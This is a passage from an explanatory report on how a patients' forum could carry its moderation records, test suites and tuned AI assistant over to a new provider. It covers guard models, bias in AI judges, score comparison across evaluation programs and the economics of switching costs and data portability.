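Suppose a moderator took down the post "Two at night worked better for me than one", and the log holds only the post and the word "removed". A new model could interpret this as a ban on naming amounts, on describing one's own treatment or on taking more than the label allows. The post may even have been harmless, and removed only because the moderator closed the whole thread after a quarrel. A log that also gave the reason for the removal would show which explanation is right.

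| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | "Two at night worked better for me than one" |
| Context | Reply to a new member who asked whether to double her tablets |
| Rule and version | Rule 4, no dosing advice; rulebook of March 2025 |
| Decision | Removed by moderator M7 |
| Reason | Works as advice because it answers a question about doses; would be fine in a treatment diary |
| Appeal | Author appealed; moderator M2 upheld the removal |

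The version matters because a decision that was right under an old rulebook may be wrong under the current one.

Real logs are rarely this complete. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits that publish their logs. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments (16%) had a readable reason. At that rate, the forum would have reasons for about 4,800 of its decisions. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put an entire thread under review, so those entries show little about the comments themselves. Most of these subreddits were political or controversial, so a patients' forum may keep better or worse notes.

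### Past decisions as examples

The quickest way to reuse the records is to put a few in the prompt, next to the rulebook, when a model judges a new post. Randomly chosen examples don't help much. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o two or four random past decisions from a subreddit, and its accuracy either fell or rose by less than four points.

Similar cases work better, at least for some models. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text. Jev had to name the rule a comment broke or recognise that it broke none. In six large subreddits, adding the five most similar past decisions from the same subreddit to the written rules raised Jev's score from 52.7% to 65.1%. Across the full test set, the score rose only from 48.4% to 53.6%, and always answering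 "no rules broken" would score 50%. A second model, Laya, did slightly worse with the past decisions in the large subreddits.

Models also differ in how readily they copy a wrong decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on refund, warranty and claim requests that were close calls under written policies. Each request came with three near-identical past cases, and only the recorded decisions were changed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate was 39 points higher when the records read "approve" instead of "deny". Warning it that past decisions might be wrong, and that the written criteria decide, reduced the difference to 22 points. The recorded decisions had no such effect on the largest Claude and GPT models. Those models would probably copy fewer of the forum's old mistakes, but they might also learn fewer of its local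 habits from examples.

The examples affected the result even without recorded decisions. All six Claude and GPT models approved the borderline request less often when the past cases clearly deserved approval than when they deserved denial, by 13 to 41 points. The request probably looked weak beside stronger ones. Similarly, a prompt full of flagrant overdose advice might make a mild dosing tip look harmless. The forum should test examples that fall just on either side of the line.

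A system can also decide by a vote among past cases. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. One model summarises a new post and keeps its riskiest phrases, and another turns the result into a list of numbers for comparing posts. The system then finds the 16 most similar past cases. Each counts as a vote for its own label if its similarity to the new post passes a threshold stored with that case. If none passes, a person decides.

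This makes a rule change easier to apply, because moderators have to relabel the affected cases but don't have to retrain a model. In Xiaohongshu's test on 50,000 posts, a policy change altered the labels of 20% of them. The voting system's average recall, the share of each category that it found, fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned model's recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, though it apparently wasn't retrained on the new labels.

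The forum could move the text, labels and reasons in such a library to any system, but it would have to recompute the lists of numbers for a new comparison model and then reset the thresholds.

### Past decisions as training data

A classifier takes more records to build than a prompt, but it can reproduce a community's decisions more accurately. Zhan and colleagues trained small open-weight models on 8,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits, half of which moderators had removed. The best model agreed with the moderators 77.9% of the time on average, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o given only the written rules and 50% for guessing. Averaged over the small models, accuracy ranged from about 91% on r/changemyview to 60% on r/AskReddit. The comments dated from 2016 and 2017, so the test doesn't show how well a classifier keeps up with changing norms.

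These rates are too low for automatic removal. In a typical feed, perhaps 5% of posts break a rule. Of 1,000 such posts, the best model, at its average rates, would correctly flag about 39 and wrongly flag about 210. The forum could use such a classifier to choose posts for moderators to check.

Classifiers carry over only partly to other communities. When Zhan and colleagues applied models trained on other subreddits to three target subreddits, average accuracy was 58% on r/askscience, 64% on r/IAmA and 69% on r/movies. Similar size, topic or rules did not reliably predict which models would transfer well. A sister forum for another illness would therefore need to test a borrowed classifier against its own moderators' past decisions.

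A model that reads the new community's rules may transfer better. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for It*, trained models to pick which of a community's rules a comment breaks. Their data came from Reddit and the public moderation logs of Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. The models worked on communities and rules absent from their training data.

If the forum trains a classifier on an open-weight model and runs it on its own server, it can keep using the same classifier when it changes the assistant's provider.

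### Tests and case law

Some records are more useful as tests than as training data. The forum could hold back a few hundred clear decisions and check whether a new filter reproduces them. It should keep disputed cases in a separate set. Alipour and colleagues found that human moderators disagreed in about one case in seven. On a balanced sample, where guessing would score about 0.5, the best of six language models scored 0.61 on undisputed decisions and 0.51 on disputed ones. A low score on disputed cases may mean only that the forum hasn't settled how to decide them.

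Disputed cases can also help moderators improve the rulebook. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes a method borrowed from courts, in which people or a language model find past cases that may be relevant, decide which ones resemble the new case, and use those to reach a judgment. If the same distinction keeps deciding cases, the forum can write it down as a rule.

Moderators may also follow criteria they have never stated. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) identified such criteria by training a classifier on each subreddit's deleted comments and examining the scores it gave to individual terms. Written rules rarely captured these criteria fully. A search of the forum's records might show, for example, that moderators allow amounts in treatment diaries but remove them from replies to newcomers. Once the members approve a sentence stating this rule, the forum can add it to any model's prompt.

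### Guard models that read the rulebook

A guard model that reads a policy at run time needs no training on the forum's decisions. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Each takes a written policy and a piece of text, reasons about them and returns a label. TechInformed reported that the smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so the forum could run it on its own machine.

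OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that gave the guard models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. The larger guard scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the ordinary gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the guards are slow and costly to run on everything. In its own systems, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what a similar model should check.

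The larger model handles exceptions poorly. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 1,000 conversations between users and AI models, with policies written by language models. The guard had to name every rule that a conversation broke and no others. The table shows how often it did so, in percent.

| Model | Method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions |
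|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 |

The forum's improved dose rule contains exceptions, so the forum should have a guard check one rule at a time, together with any related exceptions, although this takes more computing. The test is stricter than the forum's daily work because its conversations broke about six rules each, and getting one rule wrong made the whole answer count as a failure.

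Newer guards may do better. The 8-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026) found the full set of broken rules in 77.1% of cases on its own benchmark, and did about as well with policies of 51 to 100 rules. That benchmark differs from the one in the table, so the scores aren't comparable.

A guard also needs software to queue posts for review and store the decisions. ROOST, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on the gpt-oss-safeguard release, provides open-source tools for this. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes a review tool for human moderators that a community can host itself. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* describes a rules engine, originally built by Discord, that processes over 50 million events a day on services such as Bluesky. ROOST planned to add a "shadow mode" to Osprey in 2026 for testing rules before they take effect, along with batch runs over past data. These would let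 the forum compare a new filter with its old decisions before relying on it.

### Hosted services with fixed categories

A hosted moderation service is easier to start with because the provider has already chosen the categories, such as hate, violence and self-harm. But it might allow a friendly comment that suggests doubling a dose of medication. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) found a significant mismatch between what offensive-language classifiers detect and what Reddit moderators remove.

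Models trained on general safety categories also adapt poorly to custom rules. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) found that such models were mostly below 60% accurate at checking whether AI agents had followed particular policies, while a small model trained for that task reached 90.1%. The forum could still use a hosted service for spam or threats and its own guard for doses. When it leaves the provider, it can keep the decisions it has logged but not the provider's classifier.

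### What can leave Reddit, Mastodon and Bluesky

Moderators can retrieve their community's records through Reddit's API, which lets other programs request data. According to API Evangelist, the available records include the moderation log, the review queue, user reports and spam. The community needs a script to collect and save them. It may have to rewrite that script because, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*, Reddit is moving API apps and bots to its Developer Platform. On 13 November 2026, Reddit also stopped supporting RSS feeds, which some moderators used for alerts.

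Android Authority reported that Reddit's newer Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post fits the intent of a community's rule. The community can copy the rule but not the model that interprets it, which stays with Reddit.

Mastodon consists of separately run servers, so a community's access to its moderation records depends on who runs its server. A community with its own server has the whole database, including reports and moderators' notes, while one that uses someone else's server must ask the operator for these records. An administrator can download the list of blocked servers as a spreadsheet file, but the list shows little about how moderators judge individual posts.

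On Bluesky, a community can run a labeller, a service that attaches labels such as "spam" to posts and accounts. Other programs can read the labels, but each label refers to the post without including its text or the moderator's reason. If the author deletes the post, the label has little value as a training example.

| Platform | What can leave | Format | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Moderation log, reports and queue that moderators can read | JSON, through the API | Reddit's own models and internal records |
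| Mastodon, community's own server | Rules, reports, notes and blocklists | Database copy; CSV for server blocks | Other servers' records |
| Mastodon, someone else's server | Rules; members' own block and mute lists | Text; CSV | Reports and moderators' notes, unless the operator shares them |
| Bluesky, community's own labeller | Labels, blocklists, reports and notes | Machine-readable records; database copy | The company's internal moderation records |

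None of these formats is a common standard for a full moderation case. The forum would need to convert an export into its own table and fill in missing reasons by hand.

### Deleted posts, privacy and old mistakes

A member who deletes a post may not expect it to survive in a training file. Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit, kept posts that users had deleted. *On TheoryOfReddit* gives this as one purported reason why Pushshift lost access to Reddit's API. To preserve the lesson from a deleted post, the forum could replace the text with a short description that doesn't identify anyone, such as "answers a newcomer's dose question with own dose".

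Posts on a patients' forum also mention relatives and doctors who never joined it, and removing usernames doesn't remove those mentions. The forum should keep the full records on its own server and give an outside provider only edited cases, within the limits of personal-data law.

Moderators need protection too. The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* (2021) reported that links and images from removed posts remained visible in the removing moderator's comment history, along with the rule cited. A record like this makes it easy for an angry member to single out one volunteer. Codes such as M7 let the forum compare moderators' decisions without exporting their names.

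A new system can also learn old mistakes from old records. Alipour and colleagues found that one subreddit's keyword filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the word matched "tren". In 93% of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a person, the person approved what the bot had just removed. If an export kept only the first action, the new system would learn to repeat the bot's errors. The forum should export the final decision and mark removals that no person checked.

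Human decisions may also be biased. For instance, moderators might have removed blunt posts more often when the author wrote poor English. Before training on the records, the forum could have two moderators rejudge a few hundred old posts without seeing the author or the original decision, and correct the records where both disagree with that decision.

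## Evaluation suites as a test of the move

After a move, the forum needs to know whether its new assistant behaves like the old one. The obvious way to check is to ask it the forum's 600 test questions. The questions and their marking rules are easy to move, like the forum's other written records. The software that sends out the questions and marks the answers is harder to move because it often belongs to a provider.

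### What can tie a test to one provider

On OpenAI's Evals platform for customers, a test consisted of a file of questions, a description of the file in OpenAI's own format, and one or more graders, which are programs that mark the answers. The simplest grader checks whether an answer exactly matches an expected text. Others use an AI model to judge the answer. A short script can convert the questions to another format, but a hosted grader runs on the provider's servers, so the customer has to rebuild it elsewhere, and the new version may mark answers differently.

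Some graders also need features that only certain models offer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) has a judge model reply with A or B, then uses the probability the model gave each letter to see how close the decision was. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra doesn't report these probabilities or let customers set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A grader that depends on either feature would fail on that model, so a community is better off with graders that need only the text of an answer.

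### The closure of OpenAI's Evals platform

OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close Evals, with 30 November as the final date. The platform has probably closed by now, although on 1 December *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) still described the closure as scheduled. Gonzales warns that a test that never ran is harder to notice than one that failed, because a team's release software may approve the update anyway.

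OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source program that keeps a test in a text file and can run it on the customer's own computer. OpenAI's *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (2026) tells customers to recreate their prompts, questions and graders by hand. It warns that scores based on text similarity may differ after the move, and advises customers to check any recreated AI judge before relying on it.

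An earlier version of the guide seems to have promised more. In *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum, cboisen reported looking for a button to export a test as a ready-to-run Promptfoo file and finding only a different kind of download. Another user explained that this download contains the results of a finished run, which aren't enough to rebuild the test.

Promptfoo isn't independent of OpenAI either, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company. Promptfoo has promised to keep the program open source and keep supporting many providers. Even if that changed, a community would still have its copy of the program and its test file.

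The closure also removes a way to compare providers. As OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains, customers could use Evals to test other companies' models alongside OpenAI's.

### Open software and a shared format for results

Three other free programs can run the forum's tests: Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, HELM from Stanford University and lm-evaluation-harness from the non-profit EleutherAI. Each saves results in a different format, which makes it hard to compare a new run in one program with an old run in another.

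*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format and provides converters for all three programs. The format records who ran the test, the model, the settings and what the score means. An optional second file holds every question, answer and mark. The project's public collection covers 22,235 models, but many records are incomplete. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 27% of records name the service or platform that ran the model, and 23% give the temperature.

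The format covers only results, so the forum would still have to adapt its questions and graders to whichever program it chose. But a results file with one line per question would let the forum compare a new model with the old one years later, when the old model no longer runs.

### How the set-up changes a score

Batzner and colleagues cite a case in which Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a broad multiple-choice exam in one evaluation program and 48.8 in another. Gaps this large are unusual. When *dQwen3.5* (2026) repeated 18 published evaluations with its own software, the median gap was about two points, though two were around 13.

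Hidden faults in a test can distort scores much more. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight public sets of cybersecurity questions. One limited answers to five tokens, but Microsoft's Azure service rejects any limit below 16 for OpenAI's models, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the grader found a few correct letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Another test ignored answers that its software couldn't read, so Google's Gemma-4 scored 100% after giving only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct.

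The forum could easily make the same kind of mistake when it connects its tests to a new provider. It should count errors, empty replies and unreadable answers separately, and read some raw answers before relying on any score. Marking rules can also differ between programs. *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes a hedged answer that one program would mark wrong and another would probably mark right.

The wording of a prompt usually has a smaller effect. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2% on the same broad exam. *MÖVE* (2026), a German test for public-sector use, gave 15 models three versions of its prompts. The typical model's overall score moved by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Some models still moved as many as seven places in the ranking, because those in the middle had nearly equal scores. A forum choosing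 between two similar models should therefore try several wordings before it treats a small lead as real.

### AI judges and the models they favour

A program can check whether an answer contains "mg", but not whether it is gentle. The forum would probably use an AI judge to assess qualities like gentleness, and the choice of judge can change which model wins.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) uses 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Five AI judges chose the better answer in each pair, and each judge's choices were used to rank the nine models that wrote the answers. The table shows how many of the 36 possible pairs of models each judge ranked in the same order as the voters. Guessing would give about 18.

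| Judge | Provider | Pairs in the voters' order | Leaning compared with the voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 34 | Against Anthropic's models |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 34 | Towards Google's models |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 30 | Towards Anthropic's models |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 30 | Towards Anthropic's models |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 21 | Strongly towards Anthropic's models |

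Voters can be wrong, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily worse. But the leanings are a problem for anyone comparing providers. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) suggests using a judge from outside the model families under comparison, which isn't always enough. GPT-6 Luna comes from a third company, but it would probably still favour Anthropic if the forum used it to choose between Anthropic and Google.

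Judges may also favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this on medical answers, which are close to the forum's subject. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked that same answer, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that four older open-weight model families each got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the other judges. Much of this difference was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge.

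Other results are less clear. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two judges slightly favoured their own family and a third slightly disfavoured it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the bias disappeared when judges assessed sets of story constraints instead of written text and didn't know who had chosen them. This suggests that judges respond partly to a familiar writing style, and the forum can't remove that style from an assistant's advice.

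Judges agree much more when the criteria are specific. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini judges the same fixed criteria for marking AI tutors, and they ranked 11 models almost identically, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right 96.5% of the time on average when they only had to say whether an answer was correct. The forum should therefore ask judges "Does this answer tell the member how many tablets to take?" rather than whether the answer is good.

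Even then, the forum has to keep the judge's instructions fixed. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording them changed models' places in 43.3% of comparisons on a test of factual correctness. Changing the judge is also risky. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that newer versions of a judge are not interchangeable with older ones. An open-weight judge on the forum's own server would stay the same for as long as the forum wanted.

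Before comparing two providers, members could mark 100 answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them. If the AI judge passes more of one provider's bad answers than the other's, the forum can't trust its verdict on the two models. The forum should also save every raw answer, as Berriche and colleagues advise. If it later replaces the judge, the new judge can mark the old model's saved answers too, even after the provider has shut that model down.

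### The forum's 600 questions before and after

Suppose the forum has done all this and runs its suite on both models. The old model gets 510 questions right. The new model gets 70 of those wrong but correctly answers 45 that the old one missed.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 440 | 70 | 510 |
| Old model wrong | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Total | 485 | 115 | 600 |

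Accuracy falls only from 85% to 80.8%, but members will notice the 70 questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one doesn't. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong, here 70 / 510, or 13.7%. Dividing by all 600 questions would give 11.7%, so a forum comparing its rate with a published one should check which total the researchers used. When Chen and colleagues copied personal adapters to a newer version of a model, the rate was 23%.

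The fall in accuracy could still be luck, since another 600 questions might have suited the new model better. McNemar's test checks this using only the questions on which the two models differ:

(70 − 45)² / (70 + 45) = 625 / 115 ≈ 5.4

If the models were equally good on questions like these, each of the 115 differences would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 45 would then happen only about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). The new model is therefore probably worse on this kind of question. The true fall in accuracy is plausibly between 0.7 and 7.7 points.

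The forum can run this test only if it saved the old model's result for every question. With just the totals, 510 and 485, it would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions. The p-value would then be about 0.055, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Some answers would change even if the forum kept its old model, because models and judges both vary from run to run. *Beyond Leaderboards* reports that one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a temperature of zero. The forum should run the old model twice to estimate this variation. If the second run loses 20 questions and gains 20, perhaps 20 of the new model's 70 losses are ordinary variation.

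McNemar's test also counts every question equally. The 70 losses might all be slightly cold replies, or ten of them might be dangerous answers about overdoses. Members should read all 70, and the forum should decide before the evaluation which questions a model has to pass regardless of its total score.

### What a pass can't show

A perfect score on a small group of questions is weaker evidence than it seems. If 60 of the forum's questions are about overdoses, a model that mishandles 5% of such messages would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.95^60). The test also provides little evidence about situations that nobody thought to include, such as a new drug or a parent writing on behalf of a child.

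The 600 questions also don't test long conversations, because each is a single message. An assistant might refuse to name a dose at first and give in when the member asks for the fifth time. The forum could write some longer test conversations, but a fixed script may stop making sense once the new model replies differently from the old one. Volunteers would have to hold some of these conversations themselves.

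A pass also doesn't show that members agree with the assistant. The scoring rules reflect the views of whoever wrote them, and a member who voted against the dose rule may dislike every answer that passes. Agreement among AI judges doesn't show that members agree either. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which, when all twelve AI judges picked the same answer, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. The forum should invite members who rarely take part to try the new assistant, and turn their objections into new test questions.

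### Keeping the tests private and up to date

If the forum posts its questions and reference answers on a public page, a developer may collect them as training data. A later model could then pass because it has seen the answers. The forum can keep the suite in a members-only area, where members can still challenge a question or a scoring rule. It can't keep the questions entirely secret, because every test run sends them to the provider. It should check whether the provider is allowed to train on them, and hold back perhaps 100 questions for the final choice between models.

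Those 100 questions also give the forum a more reliable score than the other 500, because volunteers don't use them to rewrite the rulebook. If volunteers rewrite it ten times and keep the version that scores best on the 500, part of the improvement will be luck.

The suite also needs new questions as treatments and members' concerns change. Recent moderation disputes are a good source. But if the forum replaced every question at once, it couldn't tell whether a lower score came from a worse model or harder questions. It could instead replace 60 questions a year and run the old and new versions of the suite on the current model each time.

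## What switching costs and who gains from them

Even if the new assistant passes its tests, the forum has to decide whether moving is worth the money. It paid to tune its old assistant and would have to pay for much of that work again. Economists call this a switching cost, which is whatever a customer must spend or give up to change suppliers, beyond the price of the new service.

### A cheap first year and an expensive second

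The standard model of switching costs has two periods. In a simple version, two identical providers can each serve the forum for $10,000 a year. Once the forum has tuned a model with one of them, moving to the other costs $4,000. In the second year the rival can't charge less than $10,000 without losing money, so the forum's provider can charge almost $14,000 and still keep the forum. Both providers know in the first year that winning the forum will bring in an extra $4,000 later, so they bid the first year's price down to $6,000. The forum pays $20,000 over the two years, the same as if moving were free.

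Nobody gains from the switching cost in this version, because the low starting price compensates the forum in advance for the higher price later. That changes if the providers aren't identical. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, analysed two firms whose products differ, with some customers preferring each. Prices still start low and rise later, but they may be higher in both periods than they would be without switching costs. This is because customers expect a firm that gains many tied customers to charge more next year, so a price cut attracts fewer of them and firms have less reason to offer one.

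The forum may also never have received the early discount. Small customers usually pay the list price, and a provider is unlikely to have lowered it in the hope of getting 12,000 comparisons from a patients' forum. The members created much of the switching cost through their own work, and the provider benefits from it.

### When leaving pays

Let S be the switching cost, g the amount the forum would save each month with the new provider, and T the number of months the saving would last. Money saved later is worth less than money today, so with a monthly interest rate r, a saving t months away is worth g / (1 + r)^t now. Leaving pays if

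g / (1 + r) + g / (1 + r)² + … + g / (1 + r)^T > S

The left side adds up to g × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r. If the forum saves $1,000 a month for 24 months and r is 1%, the savings are worth about $21,200 today. The forum should leave if moving costs less than that.

The same formula gives the most a provider can charge above a rival's price before the forum would be better off leaving. Over 24 months, that is about $47 a month for each $1,000 of switching cost.

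The choice of T matters because the new model will eventually retire too. GPT-4.1, for example, came out in April 2025 and shuts down in January 2027, 21 months later. A forum that needs three years to recover its costs is therefore taking a considerable risk.

### Whether switching costs raise prices

Economists disagree about whether switching costs harm customers overall. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, think switching costs more often soften competition and strengthen established firms. They acknowledge that firms also use introductory offers and price wars to win customers who will later be tied to them, and that this competition can be fiercer than usual. But even if the early discount was generous, tied customers lose out when another supplier becomes better or cheaper and they can't easily switch.

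In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006) challenge this view. They modeled firms competing over many periods for loosely tied customers, fitted the model to data on frequently bought packaged goods, and found that prices may fall when switching costs appear. Such a firm sells to new and tied customers at the same time. If it raises its price, it earns more from the tied customers but loses new ones who would have become tied later.

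Cabral (2008), in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, argues that this result is fairly general as long as the switching cost is low. Beggs and Klemperer, in *Multiperiod Competition with Switching Costs*, also let competition continue indefinitely, with new customers arriving and old ones leaving, but found higher prices and profits, so modelling many periods isn't enough to produce the result.

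The size of the switching cost probably matters most for the forum. In the study by Dubé and colleagues, the cost was mainly inertia, a shopper's habit of buying the same brand, which a modest discount can overcome. Rebuilding a tuned assistant costs thousands of dollars. The packaged-goods result may describe someone with a chatbot subscription quite well, but it is a poor guide to a community with 12,000 comparisons and an adapter.

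The number and size of competitors matter too. Fabra and Garcia's *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* finds that switching costs can raise prices in the short run when one firm is much larger than the other, but make competition fiercer in the long run as the firms become more equal. It concludes that switching costs are a concern only in concentrated markets. There is also some evidence from a real market. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* found that AT&T and MCI cut their toll-free prices once American businesses could keep their numbers when they changed carriers.

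The provider's other customers give the forum some protection. Most of them haven't tuned a model and could leave quickly, so a provider that charges everyone the same price per token can't raise it far. It could still raise the forum's price by charging separately for tuned models.

### How easier exit can backfire

Data portability, the ability to take data to another supplier, lowers the cost of leaving. The two-year example suggests why this doesn't always save customers money. In the table, portability cuts the cost of leaving from $4,000 to $1,000 for two services, one expensive to run and one cheap.

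| Yearly cost of running the service | Cost of leaving | First-year price | Second-year price | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | $11,000 | $20,000 |
| $2,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |

With the expensive service, portability saves the customer $3,000 of overcharging in the second year but removes a $3,000 discount in the first. With the cheap service, competition without portability would push the first-year price down to −$2,000, but firms can rarely pay people to join, because people would take the money and never use the service. The price therefore stops at zero and the firm keeps the other $2,000, which portability returns to the customer.

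Jeon, Menicucci and Nasr (2023), in *Compatibility Choices, Switching Costs, and Data Portability*, reach the same conclusion in a fuller model, where firms sell products that people use together. If compatibility between rivals' products is fixed, portability helps consumers only when firms would charge less than zero if they could. But portability also leads firms to make their products compatible more often. Without it, when switching costs are high, firms may make their products incompatible to weaken future competition, which harms consumers.

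A provider can partly get around the zero limit by giving new customers free credits. *Data portability and competition* (Jeon and Menicucci, 2023) finds that portability makes firms compete harder for customers who are already tied to a provider, but spend less on attracting them in the first place. Whether customers gain overall depends on how much of that spending becomes something they value. When that share is intermediate, both customers and firms gain.

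These results also mean that portability affects old and new customers differently. A community that has already tuned its model has received any introductory discount it was going to get, so a new right to export can only help it, but one that signs up later may get a less generous first offer.

Lam and Liu (2019) argue in *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?* that portability may lead people to give the established firm more data, because they expect to be able to leave. If the firm learns things from the data that customers can't export, leaving can become harder.

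Suppose each of the forum's comparisons is worth $2 to any provider, and the current provider's analysis adds another $0.50 that the forum can't take with it. Without a right to export, the forum cautiously supplies 2,000 comparisons and would lose $5,000 by leaving. With that right, it supplies all 12,000 and can take them with it, but would lose $6,000 worth of analysis. Lam and Liu conclude that the effect on competition depends on which kinds of data customers can move. A right to export a tuned model's training file without the adapter or test history could increase the loss from leaving in the same way.

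New providers may suffer as well. *The Impact of Data Portability on Platform Competition* finds that lowering switching costs can unintentionally hinder entry, because an established platform then competes harder against newcomers. A firm whose customers can't easily leave may prefer to keep its price high and let a newcomer have everyone else. Once those customers can leave, the firm has a reason to cut its price and compete for the whole market.

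All of this is theory, and none of it concerns tuned AI models. It shows that portability can backfire, but not how often.

### How often AI customers change models

People who use AI models without tuning them seem to switch models quickly. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that in December 2025, the ten leading models there handled about 60% of the traffic. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February.

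The shift went further in 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January to 23% in July. These models' weekly traffic still nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, so the falling share may reflect new uses more than departing customers. Some customers did leave, though. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

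OpenRouter's data probably overstate how easily a typical customer can switch, since its users chose a service designed for trying different models. Customers can also change models without changing providers. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models took usage mainly from older Sonnet models.

The same study examined companies using Microsoft's Azure, where OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones at the time. The share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of those companies relied on a single model for over 90% of their usage. The researchers think companies were mostly experimenting. If so, a company's use of a second model is weak evidence that it is ready to move to it.

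Some customers also stay with older models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3/R1 still received more requests than the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 in a sample of hosted open-weight models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that most groups of new users on OpenRouter disappeared quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month. They suggest that these models were the first to solve a particular problem, and that customers then built their systems around them. That is plausible, but we can't tell from usage records whether customers stayed because switching was hard or because they liked the models.

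Individuals often use several chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey conducted mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Of 170 active users, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months. The paper calls switching costs negligible, but users' answers about prices suggest some attachment. If ChatGPT's price rose by 25%, 44% of its 69 paying users said they would keep their plan, 22% would choose a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI tools. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents were unusually keen users.

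None of these studies measures how often customers with tuned models leave. Demirer and colleagues deliberately left fine-tuning out, and the other usage figures don't report it separately. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur (2026) argue that switching costs are minimal for customers who only send requests to a model, because routing software can redirect the requests, but that these costs build up when customers add stored memory, documents, test suites and fine-tuning. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to encourage such additions because selling plain model access will earn the companies little. High turnover on OpenRouter is therefore very weak evidence about whether the forum could leave.

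### The forum's bill

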